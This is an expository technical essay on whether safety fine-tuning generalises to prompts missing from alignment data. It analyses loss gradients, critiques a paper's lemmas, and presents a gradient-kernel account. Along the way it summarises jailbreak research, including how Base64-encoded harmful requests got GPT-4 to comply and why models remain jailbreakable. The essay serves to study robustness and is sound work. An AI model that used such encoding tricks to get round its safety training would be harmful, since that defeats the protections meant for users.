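# Safety training and the inputs its data does not cover: what the gradient does and does not reach

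## What a safety loss is, and which inputs it is averaged over

Safety training is the stage at which developers train a language model to decline harmful requests. They use example prompts and responses, often with a label or score that ranks one response above another. No set of examples contains everything that people will later type, so how does safety training affect the model's response to an input unlike anything in its data?

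A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these weights by pretraining the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, code and scientific papers. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. To make it behave safely, developers then train it on the alignment dataset, which consists of prompts, responses and any preference labels or rewards.

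Safety data is tiny compared with pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures, because the Allen Institute for AI released all the data behind the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The first stage of later training for the smaller "thinking" model used 2.27 million examples, about 90,000 of them from safety collections. In the next stage, about 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts were safety prompts.

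Researchers start from the same few formulas but disagree about what follows from the gap. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* that a model falls back on its pretrained behaviour for inputs outside the alignment data. Others reply that a model uses the same weights for every input, so training on some inputs changes its outputs on the rest.

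### The loss and its gradient

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on its training examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights, one entry per weight, and each training step moves the weights a short distance against it. Lian and colleagues write the loss of safety training in a general form that covers most current methods:

L(θ) = E[f(x, y, θ)] + γR(θ)

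Here θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt and y for a response. The function f scores the model on one example, and E takes the average over the alignment dataset. This average is the safety term, and its derivative is the safety gradient. The regulariser R keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and γ ≥ 0 sets how much that closeness counts.

That earlier version is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the current stage, known as the reference model. The usual measure of distance from it is the KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over responses,

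KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

which is zero when the two agree and grows when p favours responses that q makes rare. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, only the model in training depends on θ. The reference model and any reward model stay fixed, so a training step changes neither.

In theory, the safety loss is averaged over the distribution that prompts come from. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) describes how developers in practice replace this with an average over a finite list of prompts, and the training run never uses the wider distribution.

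### Three ways to fill in the formula

**Supervised fine-tuning** is the simplest case. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The safety term is

−E[log π(y | x)],

so lowering it raises the probability of the responses in the dataset. For a response of many tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the loss counts only the assistant's tokens: the model learns what to write after a prompt, and gets no training in writing the prompt.

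People supplied both the prompts and the responses in the early datasets. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and hired labellers, and the labellers wrote the responses. Olmo 3's safety prompts came from existing public collections, and DeepSeek R1, a model from another developer, wrote the answers. Lian and colleagues add a regulariser to this method, penalising the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. Ouyang and colleagues describe no such penalty at this stage.

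**Reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF, needs a second model. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) whose scores reproduce the labellers' choices. They then train the language model to score well without straying far from the reference model π₀:

L(θ) = −E[r(x, y)] + β E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))]

The model in training now generates the responses y, so f is best read as an average over everything the model might answer to x. The prompts, however, still come from a list. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) put both the reward and the KL divergence inside one average over the training prompts, and note that during this stage the reward model scores only responses to those prompts.

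InstructGPT's alignment dataset held 31,000 customer prompts. The main version's loss also had a third term, which raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This term covered text far beyond the alignment dataset, but it rewarded the model for predicting that text whether or not it was safe.

Recent recipes vary in whether their reinforcement learning targets safety. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run for safety whose prompts came from the harmful categories of WildJailbreak, a public collection that Olmo 3 also drew on. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category, and dropped the KL term. The larger Olmo 3 thinking model's safety score still rose from 65.3 to 68.8 over that stage, and to 83.6 after a longer run. This rise is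 hard to interpret because the chat prompts came partly from sources that may contain harmful requests.

**Direct preference optimisation**, or DPO, removes the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the RLHF objective and solve it for the best possible model:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the equation gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). A comparison between two responses to one prompt depends only on the difference in their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs, with y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

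L(θ) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))], with r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. There is no separate regulariser. The reference model sits inside the safety term, and β governs how strongly it holds. The gradient is

∇L = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · (∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x))]

The difference of the two ∇log terms is a direction in weight space that makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Training steps go against the gradient, which has a minus sign in front, so they follow this direction. The σ factor weights each pair. When training begins, the model equals its reference, so both r̂ values are zero and every pair has weight one half. The weight falls towards zero as the model learns to rank a pair correctly and rises towards one if it ranks the pair wrongly.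 Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

In the standard recipe for preference pairs, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. *How I Aligned Your Model* uses no human labellers. The model samples several answers to each harmful prompt, and if these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred response y⁺ and the unsafe answer becomes the rejected response y⁻. Olmo 3's thinking models learned from pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. Even on safety prompts, the label "preferred" recorded which model wrote the response, and nobody judged which response was safer.

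*DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts all of these methods into one formula, in which the gradient is an average of ∇log π over prompts and responses, with each term multiplied by a method-specific coefficient. Depending on the method, the responses come from the dataset, a frozen earlier model, or the current model. The prompts always come from the fine-tuning set. A model that samples its own answers can therefore be trained on responses that no one wrote in advance, but only on responses to prompts in that set.

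### What a missing input contributes

The mass of an input is the probability that a distribution gives it, and the support of the distribution is the set of inputs with mass above zero. Call inputs inside the support of the alignment dataset covered and the others uncovered. If D(x) is the mass of prompt x, and f(x, θ) is the model's average score on that prompt, the safety term is a sum:

Σ D(x) f(x, θ)

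An uncovered prompt has D(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the safety term, however the model responds to it. Two models that agree on every covered prompt therefore have the same safety term, even if one refuses every uncovered harmful request and the other complies with them all.

Taken literally, this applies to nearly every input, because the support of a finite list contains only the items on it, and moving one comma in a prompt is enough to put it outside. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and labellers preferred the largest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in about 85 per cent of comparisons. Most of those prompts were presumably uncovered in the strict sense, yet training had still changed the answers. Lian and colleagues draw a looser boundary, around all inputs in the format of the alignment data,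 such as those with the markers of a chat template. But an input inside that boundary still contributes zero to the sum if it is not in the training data. A new customer's ordinary question and a request in cipher both contribute zero, so the zero cannot by itself explain why a model would handle one well and the other badly.

An input that the training data covers may still contribute nothing to the gradient. The reinforcement learning used for Olmo 3 samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, every difference is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, so Ettinger and colleagues filter such groups out. This could happen with a harmful prompt that the model doesn't refuse in any of its samples. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for RLHF. When the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to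 the responses that the model being trained is likely to produce, the expected reward rises very slowly, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

The gradient itself invites a misreading. It is tempting to speak of the safety gradient "at" an uncovered input and to call it zero. But the sum over prompts has already happened by the time the gradient exists:

∇ Σ D(x) f(x, θ) = Σ D(x) ∇f(x, θ)

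The gradient of the safety loss is a single vector with one entry for each weight and none for individual inputs. A prompt the training data does not cover adds nothing to that vector, but the training step still changes the weights the model uses on every prompt. The gradient kernel, a separate quantity, measures how much a step on one input changes the output on another.

### A model with two prompts

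The two ideas coincide in one kind of model, a lookup table with separate parameters for every prompt. Theorists call it a tabular policy, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) obtains it as a special case of a more general model by giving every pair of prompt and response its own parameter. Razin and colleagues use it for some of their proofs because guarantees about real networks are hard to obtain. The derivation in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that in such a model, the gradient for a prompt involves only that prompt's own column of parameters.

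Suppose there are two harmful prompts, a and b, and only a is in the alignment dataset. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model can only refuse or comply, and that it has one parameter per prompt, the logit z, which is the log-odds of refusing. The probability of refusal is then σ(z). Before safety training, the model refuses each prompt with probability 0.1, so both logits are log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.20.

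The loss is −log p(refuse | a), with no regulariser. Its derivative with respect to the logit at a is −(1 − 0.1) = −0.9. Its derivative with respect to the logit at b is 0, because that parameter does not appear in the loss. The safety gradient is the vector (−0.9, 0). One gradient descent step of size 1 raises the logit at a by 0.9, to about −1.30, and the probability of refusal there to about 0.21. Two more steps of the same size raise that probability above one half. The probability of refusal at b remains 0.1 after all three steps.

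The claim that uncovered inputs keep their pretrained behaviour is exactly true in this model because b has its own parameter, which no prompt has in a real language model. Once a and b share weights, the loss alone no longer determines behaviour on b, and views differ on whether training on a changes that behaviour, in which direction, and whether the regulariser keeps it close to the pretrained behaviour.

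## The view that uncovered inputs get no safety training and keep pretrained behaviour

A lookup table would keep its pretrained behaviour exactly on any prompt missing from the alignment dataset. Lian and colleagues argue that real language models behave in much the same way, and support this with two lemmas and two theorems. The underlying idea goes back to 2023, when researchers were trying to explain why people could so easily persuade chatbots to drop their refusals.

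### Abilities that extend further than refusals

A jailbreak is an altered prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, "mismatched generalization", is the forerunner of Lian and colleagues' view. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training does not cover. When a prompt relies on one of these abilities, the model can understand and answer it but has not been trained to refuse it.

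Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They thought it likely that GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 during pretraining, and that its safety data contained no requests written that way. They took 32 harmful prompts based on the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of them when asked plainly, and 11 when both the request and the answer were in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded version, and 29 of its 32 responses were too unclear to classify. The weakness appeared only in the model that could read the code. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not close the gap between their abilities and their safety training, and might widen it, because safety training would have to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning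 safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The same experiment counts against a strict reading of the idea. When only the request was in Base64 and the answer could be in plain English, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 prompts and refused 28. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused 31. A model that fell back on its pretrained behaviour would be unlikely to refuse so often. Either the safety data included Base64, or much of the training on ordinary requests carried over to it. Outsiders could not tell which, because neither company had published its data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) later tested the hypothesis by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

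Wei and colleagues trace the mismatch to the range of the training data. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that safe behaviour may also be harder to generalise from the same amount of data. It analyses a textbook control problem in which a controller must steer a simple system efficiently, with or without a safety requirement that it withstand disturbances. The best controller changes more sharply from task to task when it has to be safe. In experiments, student models imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but did considerably worse on new tasks when the teacher was safe. Controllers are very different from chatbots, but the result shows how safety can generalise less well than ability even when both are learned from the same tasks.

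### From missing data to a missing gradient

Wei and colleagues offer a hypothesis about what models tend to do, while Lian and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that safety training does not affect how models respond to uncovered inputs. We can give Lian and colleagues' argument its best chance by assuming that the dataset contains every input in its format, so that their looser boundary around covered inputs coincides with the support.

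**Lemma 1** compares supports. The alignment data's support lies strictly inside the pretraining data's support, so there are inputs that the model met in pretraining and never met in safety training. Lian and colleagues give three reasons:

- Templates and formatting rules confine alignment data to a narrow part of the space of possible text.
- Alignment data is often less than 0.1 per cent of the size of the pretraining data.
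- Curators filter harmful content out of alignment data, while pretraining data includes it.

The strictness is easy to accept, since one missing web page is enough to establish it. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because safety collections such as Olmo 3's contain many harmful requests. Curators mostly leave out harmful answers presented as good ones. The lemma therefore doesn't show that harmful requests are the ones missing.

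**Lemma 2** concerns the safety gradient. Let p be the probability that the pretraining distribution gives to covered inputs, and let ε be an upper limit on the length of the gradient. Lian and colleagues measure the gradient by its root-mean-square length over the pretraining distribution and obtain

‖∇L‖ ≤ ε√p,

where L is here the safety term alone. If covered inputs make up one ten-thousandth of pretraining, √p is 0.01 and the bound is a hundredth of ε. They conclude that the safety gradient "effectively vanishes" for an uncovered input. They then compare it with the gradient of the regulariser R, which they take to stay active everywhere:

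η(x) = ‖∇L‖ / (γ‖∇R‖)

As x moves away from the covered inputs, they argue, η(x) falls to zero and the model reverts to its pretrained behaviour.

**Theorem 1** turns this into a formula for the model's responses. Write π₀ for the pretrained model, a(x, y) for how strongly safety training favours response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) for the penalty that the regulariser puts on it. After training, the probability of y is

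- π₀(y | x) exp(a(x, y) − γc(x, y)) / Z(x) if x is covered;
- π₀(y | x) exp(−γc(x, y)) if x is uncovered.

The safety score a appears only in the first line. Theorem 2 bounds risk, the expected harmfulness of a response on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives an upper bound for covered inputs that falls as the safety score rises, and a lower bound for uncovered inputs that depends on the pretrained model's risk.

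If all four results held, better safety data in the same format would be of little use, because however safe the model became on covered inputs, an attacker could get around the training just by using a different format.

### Where the argument is exact

The conclusion does hold in a lookup table, and reinforcement-learning theory has long had the formula for it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) studies an agent that chooses actions in different states and stores a separate probability for every action in every state. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to one of these probabilities is, up to a constant,

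d(s) Q(s, a),

where d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect after taking action a there. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, s is the prompt, a is the response and d(s) is the prompt's mass in the training data. If that mass is zero the derivative is exactly zero, however large the reward for a safe response would have been.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* treats gaps in training coverage as a serious obstacle. Its guarantees for lookup-table policies depend on a "distribution mismatch coefficient", the largest ratio between how often a good policy visits a state and how much weight the training distribution gives that state. If training gives no weight to a state that a good policy visits, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The paper analyses neural networks separately, as a restricted class that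 may not be able to represent every policy.

Theorem 1 relies on the same separation between prompts. Lian and colleagues prove it by finding, for each prompt separately, the distribution over responses that best balances a high score on a, a low penalty and a small KL divergence from π₀. The solution has the same form as the formula behind DPO, with pretrained probabilities multiplied by the exponential of a score. Solving for each prompt separately assumes that the model can change its responses to one prompt without changing its responses to any other. A network with shared weights generally can't do this, so the absence of a loss term for a prompt doesn't by itself show that training leaves the model's responses to that prompt unchanged.

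### The gradient bound recalculated

Lemma 2 is meant to supply that argument. In the proof, Lian and colleagues write the safety gradient as an average over the alignment dataset, then integrate its squared length over the pretraining distribution. They split the integral into a covered and an uncovered part, and set the uncovered part to zero because they take the gradient to be "undefined (or zero)" there. The covered part is at most ε²p, so taking the square root gives a bound of ε√p.

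The third step is wrong because the safety gradient is a single vector, G, with no separate value for each input. Integrating its squared length gives p‖G‖² over the covered inputs and (1 − p)‖G‖² over the uncovered ones. The two parts add up to ‖G‖² whatever the value of p. Defining the second part as zero assumes the conclusion.

The lookup table with two prompts shows the mistake. Its safety gradient was (−0.9, 0), which has length 0.9. That length is the same whether the covered prompt makes up a tenth of the pretraining data or a billionth, because the calculation doesn't use pretraining frequencies.

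There is a consistent way to do what Lemma 2 attempts, which is to spread the gradient over inputs and then measure it against the pretraining distribution. Let g(x) be the gradient of the model's score on prompt x alone, with length at most ε. Let D(x) be the mass of x in the alignment dataset and P(x) its mass in pretraining. Then

G = Σ D(x) g(x) = Σ P(x) h(x), with h(x) = [D(x)/P(x)] g(x)

Now h really is a function of the input, and it really is zero on every uncovered one. Its size on covered inputs depends on how the alignment dataset relates to pretraining. The simplest assumption is that the dataset is the pretraining distribution restricted to covered inputs. Their masses in pretraining add up to p, and the masses in a distribution have to add up to one, so each must be divided by p. That makes D(x) = P(x)/p, and h(x) = g(x)/p. The squared norm is then

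‖h‖² = Σ P(x) ‖g(x)‖²/p² ≤ p · ε²/p² = ε²/p,

where the sum runs over covered inputs. Taking the root gives

‖h‖ ≤ ε/√p

The upper limit now has √p in the denominator, so with p at one ten-thousandth it is 100ε instead of ε/100. A looser upper limit alone does not show that the norm grows, but there is also a lower limit. The average of the squared lengths is at least the square of the average vector's length, so ‖h‖ ≥ ‖G‖/√p. For a safety gradient of a given length, the norm therefore rises as covered inputs become rarer in pretraining. G, the vector that moves the weights, has length at most ε for any p.

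The original bound would apply if developers scattered safety examples through the pretraining corpus at their natural frequency and averaged the loss over everything. The weights would then not be divided by p, so the norm would be at most ε√p and the total push towards safety would be at most pε, which is tiny. Safety training avoids this dilution because it is a separate stage with its own average. Even after pretraining on trillions of tokens, a dataset of ten thousand safety examples gets the full weight of every step in that stage.

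When Lian and colleagues later apply Lemma 2, they mistakenly put the mass of the uncovered inputs under the root instead of the mass of the covered inputs, which suggests the same confusion. With p at one ten-thousandth, that root is almost exactly 1, so the bound no longer shows that anything vanishes.

The ratio η(x) has the same problem. Neither the safety gradient nor the regulariser's gradient depends on which input a user might later type, so at each training step η has the same value for every input. The proof that η falls to zero takes a limit in which p goes to zero, but p varies between datasets, not between inputs. For a fixed dataset, if training starts from the pretrained model, η is instead infinite at first, provided the safety gradient is nonzero, because the regulariser begins at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. If training then continues until the total loss is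 at a minimum, the two gradients cancel and η is 1.

Gradients act during training, and the weights are fixed by the time someone types an unusual prompt. The prompt can only reveal how those weights respond to it, and can't make a gradient vanish or shift a balance of forces inside the model.

### The formula for uncovered inputs

Theorem 1 uses Lemma 2 to remove the safety score a(x, y) outside the covered inputs. This doesn't follow even if the lemma is true, because the lemma is about the length of a gradient, while a is a score for a response. In RLHF, for example, the reward model can score a response to any prompt, including prompts not used in training, although uncovered prompts have zero weight in the average.

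Another fault in the second line of the theorem is that its probabilities need not add up to one. Lian and colleagues derive the line with a normaliser, then set the normaliser to 1, reasoning that the penalty should be minimal outside the covered inputs. For example, a pretrained model might refuse a prompt with probability 0.1 and answer it with probability 0.9. If γ is 1 and the penalty is 0 for refusing and 1 for answering, the formula gives 0.1 for refusing and about 0.33 for answering, which add up to only about 0.43. Dividing by this total restores a proper distribution, in which the model refuses with probability 0.23.

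When the penalty is never negative, the normaliser is 1 only if the penalty is zero for every response the pretrained model might give. The formula then reduces to π₀(y | x), the pretrained model. Setting the normaliser to 1 therefore assumes what the theorem is supposed to show.

Removing the exponential factor from Theorem 1 makes it correct for a lookup table, which is the model that the proof implicitly assumes. The probability of output y on an uncovered prompt x is then π₀(y | x).

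### The risk bounds

For covered inputs, Theorem 2 states that

R(x) ≤ exp(−E[a] + γE[c]),

where R(x) is the risk and the averages run over the trained model's responses. The proof takes the harmfulness of a response to be exp(−u), with u = a − γc. That is already a strong assumption, because it makes harm an exact function of the training signal, so that a harmful answer which the labellers liked would count as harmless.

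The next step uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Here that means E[exp(−u)] ≥ exp(−E[u]). Lian and colleagues state this correctly but then use it in reverse, because the theorem requires E[exp(−u)] to be the smaller side. Suppose that u is 0 for half of the model's responses and 4 for the other half. The average of u is 2, so the claimed ceiling on average harmfulness is exp(−2), or about 0.14, but the actual average is about 0.51.

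If u is at least m for every covered prompt and response, a weaker ceiling of exp(−m) still holds for both harmfulness and its average. In the example m is 0, so the ceiling is 1, which every risk satisfies by definition. A ceiling based on the average can look reassuring even when the model gives a seriously harmful answer half the time.

For uncovered inputs the theorem states that

R(x) ≥ ½ max(0, R₀ − γΔΩ)

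R₀ is the risk of the pretrained model, Δ limits how far the weights have moved, and Ω measures the size of the regulariser's gradient. This lower bound expresses the paper's main message, that safety training leaves much of the original risk in place. Lian and colleagues define the quantities and then state the inequality without deriving it or explaining the factor of one half.

As stated, the floor can fail even in a lookup table. Lian and colleagues describe R₀ as the risk inherent in the pretrained model, which suggests one number for the whole model. Suppose the pretrained model gives only harmless answers to an uncovered request for a cake recipe. Training doesn't change the parameters for that prompt, so the risk there stays at zero. But with a small enough γ, the theorem's floor would be nearly half of the model's overall risk. Reading R₀ as the pretrained risk on that same prompt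 avoids this case, though the inequality still has no proof for a network with shared weights. Lian and colleagues also write that a larger γ makes harmful output more likely, but in their formula a larger γ lowers the floor if Δ and Ω stay the same.

A valid bound of this general kind is easy to prove. Suppose that the risk on prompt x changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the weights move. Then after training

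R(x) ≥ R₀(x) − KΔ,

where R₀(x) is the pretrained risk on that prompt. A small movement of the weights can remove only a limited amount of risk. But this holds for covered and uncovered prompts alike, so it gives no reason to expect a break at the edge of the alignment data. To get one, a proof would have to show that outputs on uncovered prompts are less sensitive to the particular weight changes that safety training makes. That is a question about the gradient kernel, and supports can't settle it.

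### Successful attacks have several possible causes

Lian and colleagues also tested their view by attacking 23 models. The attacks drew harmful answers from all of them, with a success rate of 100 per cent on 19. This is strong evidence that safety training left these models open to attack, but much weaker evidence that a missing gradient is the reason.

If safety training left behaviour on uncovered inputs unchanged, a safety-trained model and its pretrained original would respond alike to the same uncovered prompt. Testing this requires both models, because the attack success rate for the trained model alone doesn't measure how much training changed. That rate could be near 100 per cent even if training made responses to most uncovered prompts safer, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works for each request.

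Other causes would produce the same failures. Competing objectives, Wei and colleagues' other explanation, can make a model comply with a kind of request it has often been trained to refuse. The model may also have learned the wrong rule from the safety data. If refusals in training always come with the markers of a chat template, the model may learn to refuse only when it sees those markers. From the outside, that failure would look the same as one caused by a missing gradient, even though the gradient caused it. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to train copies of one model on safety datasets that differ only in which formats they cover.

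### The case without the lemmas

The view does not depend on Lemma 2. Safety training starts from the pretrained weights, and the safety term does not reward refusals on uncovered prompts, so any refusal there is a by-product of training on something else. Pretrained behaviour is therefore the natural default, and it persists unless a side effect of training displaces it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides experimental support for this kind of persistence. It compares models that had different text about AI in their pretraining data and then went through identical later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, a model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned responses 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with the ordinary mix. The later training reduced misalignment in every model but did not erase the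 difference between them, so the pretrained tendency persisted in a weaker form.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a conclusion close to Lian and colleagues' without mentioning a missing gradient. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what it asks about, and a query, which is how it asks. An attacker may change the query but has to keep the concept. Their first result is that a model which has learned its pretraining data well will imitate that data on harmful concepts too. The average error of this imitation is at most

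(training error + ϱ) / α,

where ϱ allows for the difference between the training sample and the full distribution, and α is the share of pretraining prompts with a harmful concept. The bound is informative only if α isn't too small. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the error on harmful prompts could be a thousand times the figure in brackets.

Su and colleagues' second result is that an attacker can still find queries that jailbreak the model after safety training. The proof explicitly assumes that safety training does not remove harmful responses from the set the model can produce. This assumption is reasonable, and they cite experiments in which researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models by keeping the requests direct and changing only how the software samples from the model's probabilities. Alignment datasets cover direct requests best, so if the model can still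 give harmful answers to those, getting one from an unusual prompt is not evidence that the safety gradient failed to reach that prompt.

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), a more recent analysis, treats coverage as a matter of degree rather than drawing a sharp boundary between covered and uncovered inputs. It examines when training on general trick questions will help a model recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. In its simplified model, this depends on how much the variations in wording at test time overlap with those in training. Where overlap is low, the benefit is "not guaranteed by this training data", which is a weaker claim than Lian and colleagues' and easier to defend. Low overlap alone doesn't rule out that the training changed the model's response to such a prompt.

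## The view that shared weights carry safety training to uncovered inputs

Safety training can change a model's answer to a prompt that adds nothing to the safety loss, because it changes the weights the model uses to produce that answer. Researchers who study "learning dynamics", or how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions on others, have a formula for the size and direction of that change. The change depends on how much the gradients at the two prompts overlap, and Lian and colleagues' Lemma 2 leaves out this overlap.

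### What a step on one prompt does to another

Let x be a prompt in the alignment dataset with training response y, and let x′ be a prompt outside it. To choose the next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Write z(x) for this list of scores and π(x) for the probabilities that the model derives from them. A gradient descent step of size η on the loss L(x, y) changes the weights by

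θ_new − θ = −η ∇L(x, y).

If the step is small, the change in the log-probabilities at x′ is close to linear:

log π_new(x′) − log π(x′) ≈ ∇log π(x′) · (θ_new − θ)

The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. The chain rule therefore splits each of the two gradients into a part for how the weights move the scores and a part for what the scores then do. Multiplying everything out gives the decomposition that Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply to language models:

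Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The error is of order η², as Ren (2025) shows in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that sets out the full derivation.

The push comes from G, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores at x. In supervised fine-tuning, G equals π(x) minus a vector with a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. G is large while the model gives the training response a low probability, and it shrinks towards zero as the model learns that response.

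K is the gradient kernel, ∇z(x′)∇z(x)ᵀ. Each row of ∇z(x) contains the derivatives of one token's score with respect to every weight, so each entry of K is the dot product of a gradient at x′ and a gradient at x. If the entry for a refusal token is positive, a weight change that raises the token's score at x also raises it at x′. If every entry is zero, the step has no first-order effect at x′.

A depends only on the model's current predictions at x′. It subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the current probabilities, from each token's change. The subtraction is needed because raising all the scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

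For a whole dataset the contributions add up:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) Σ D(x) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Setting D(x′) to zero removes only the term of this sum where x and x′ are the same prompt. That term is often large, because a gradient overlaps fully with itself. In a lookup table, the other terms are zero anyway, because different prompts share no parameters and K between them is zero. A neural network uses most of its weights on any two prompts, so K between them would be zero only if many products happened to cancel.

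Ren illustrates this with a network that learns to read handwritten digits. One large step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and barely affected an image of a 0. In another experiment, a small network learned to sort artificial points, some of them mislabelled, into three classes. The prediction for a mislabelled point first moved towards its true class and only later towards its assigned label, because the influence of correctly labelled neighbours initially outweighed that of the point itself.

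### The two prompts with shared features

The example of prompts a and b needs only one change. Each prompt previously had its own logit. Now let the logit be

z(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is a feature vector of length one that represents the prompt, and w is a set of weights that both prompts share. The gradient of z(x) with respect to w is φ(x), so the kernel between a and b is simply the overlap φ(a) · φ(b).

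As before, the model starts by refusing both prompts with probability 0.1, and training rewards refusal only at a. G is still −0.9, so a step of size 1 adds 0.9φ(a) to w. This raises the logit at a by 0.9 and the logit at b by 0.9 times the overlap.

| Overlap of a and b | Refusal at b before training | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
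| −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The probability of refusal at the covered input a rises exactly as it did in the lookup table, whatever the overlap between a and the uncovered input b. Transfer to b can therefore be positive, absent (as in the lookup table) or negative, and the training loss is the same in all three cases.

For the first row, A at b is 0.9, so the decomposition predicts a rise of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.486, in the log-probability of refusal. The actual rise is 0.471, so the approximation is good here even though a step of size 1 is not small.

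An overlap of 0.6 is also realistic. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports that the cosine between the final-layer features of different samples averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with lowest values of 0.25 and 0.04. This overlap accounts for only part of the kernel, and the rest comes from how the weights in earlier layers shape the features. Tomihari proves that if feature overlaps are never negative, the feature-overlap part raises the score of the token it was trained on more than that of any other token, in every context. Training a model to open with a refusal would then push it towards the same opening everywhere, though the other part of the kernel can strengthen or cancel this effect. These averages also don't give the overlap between a plain request and the same request in cipher.

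### How well the kernel describes real fine-tuning

The formula is accurate for one small step, but safety training takes thousands. If K stayed constant, researchers could measure it once and add up the effects of all the steps. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), which introduced an earlier form of the decomposition, notes that K stays almost constant in very wide networks that start from suitable random weights and train with very small steps. A pretrained language model meets none of these conditions exactly.

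Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On eight tasks, training consistently behaved as a fixed kernel predicts, in that the kernel changed little and a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement. This prediction failed mostly on tasks whose wording was unnatural as a fill-in-the-blank question. Their explanation is that a model needs to change only slightly if pretraining has already nearly taught it the task. That may also apply to refusal, since pretraining data contains many refusals, but their experiments did not include any safety task.

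Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, later tracked the kernel in two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while training a small set of added weights. The kernel's overall magnitude changed, but its cosine with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They then used the initial kernel to pick general-purpose examples that should help with medicine, finance, law and psychology. Adding 9,000 of these to 1,000 examples from the target field raised average scores by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, compared with less than one point from the target field's examples alone. Some of that gain came from having more data of any kind, but examples chosen with the kernel also beat random ones. Gradient overlap can therefore help predict useful transfer between quite different texts.

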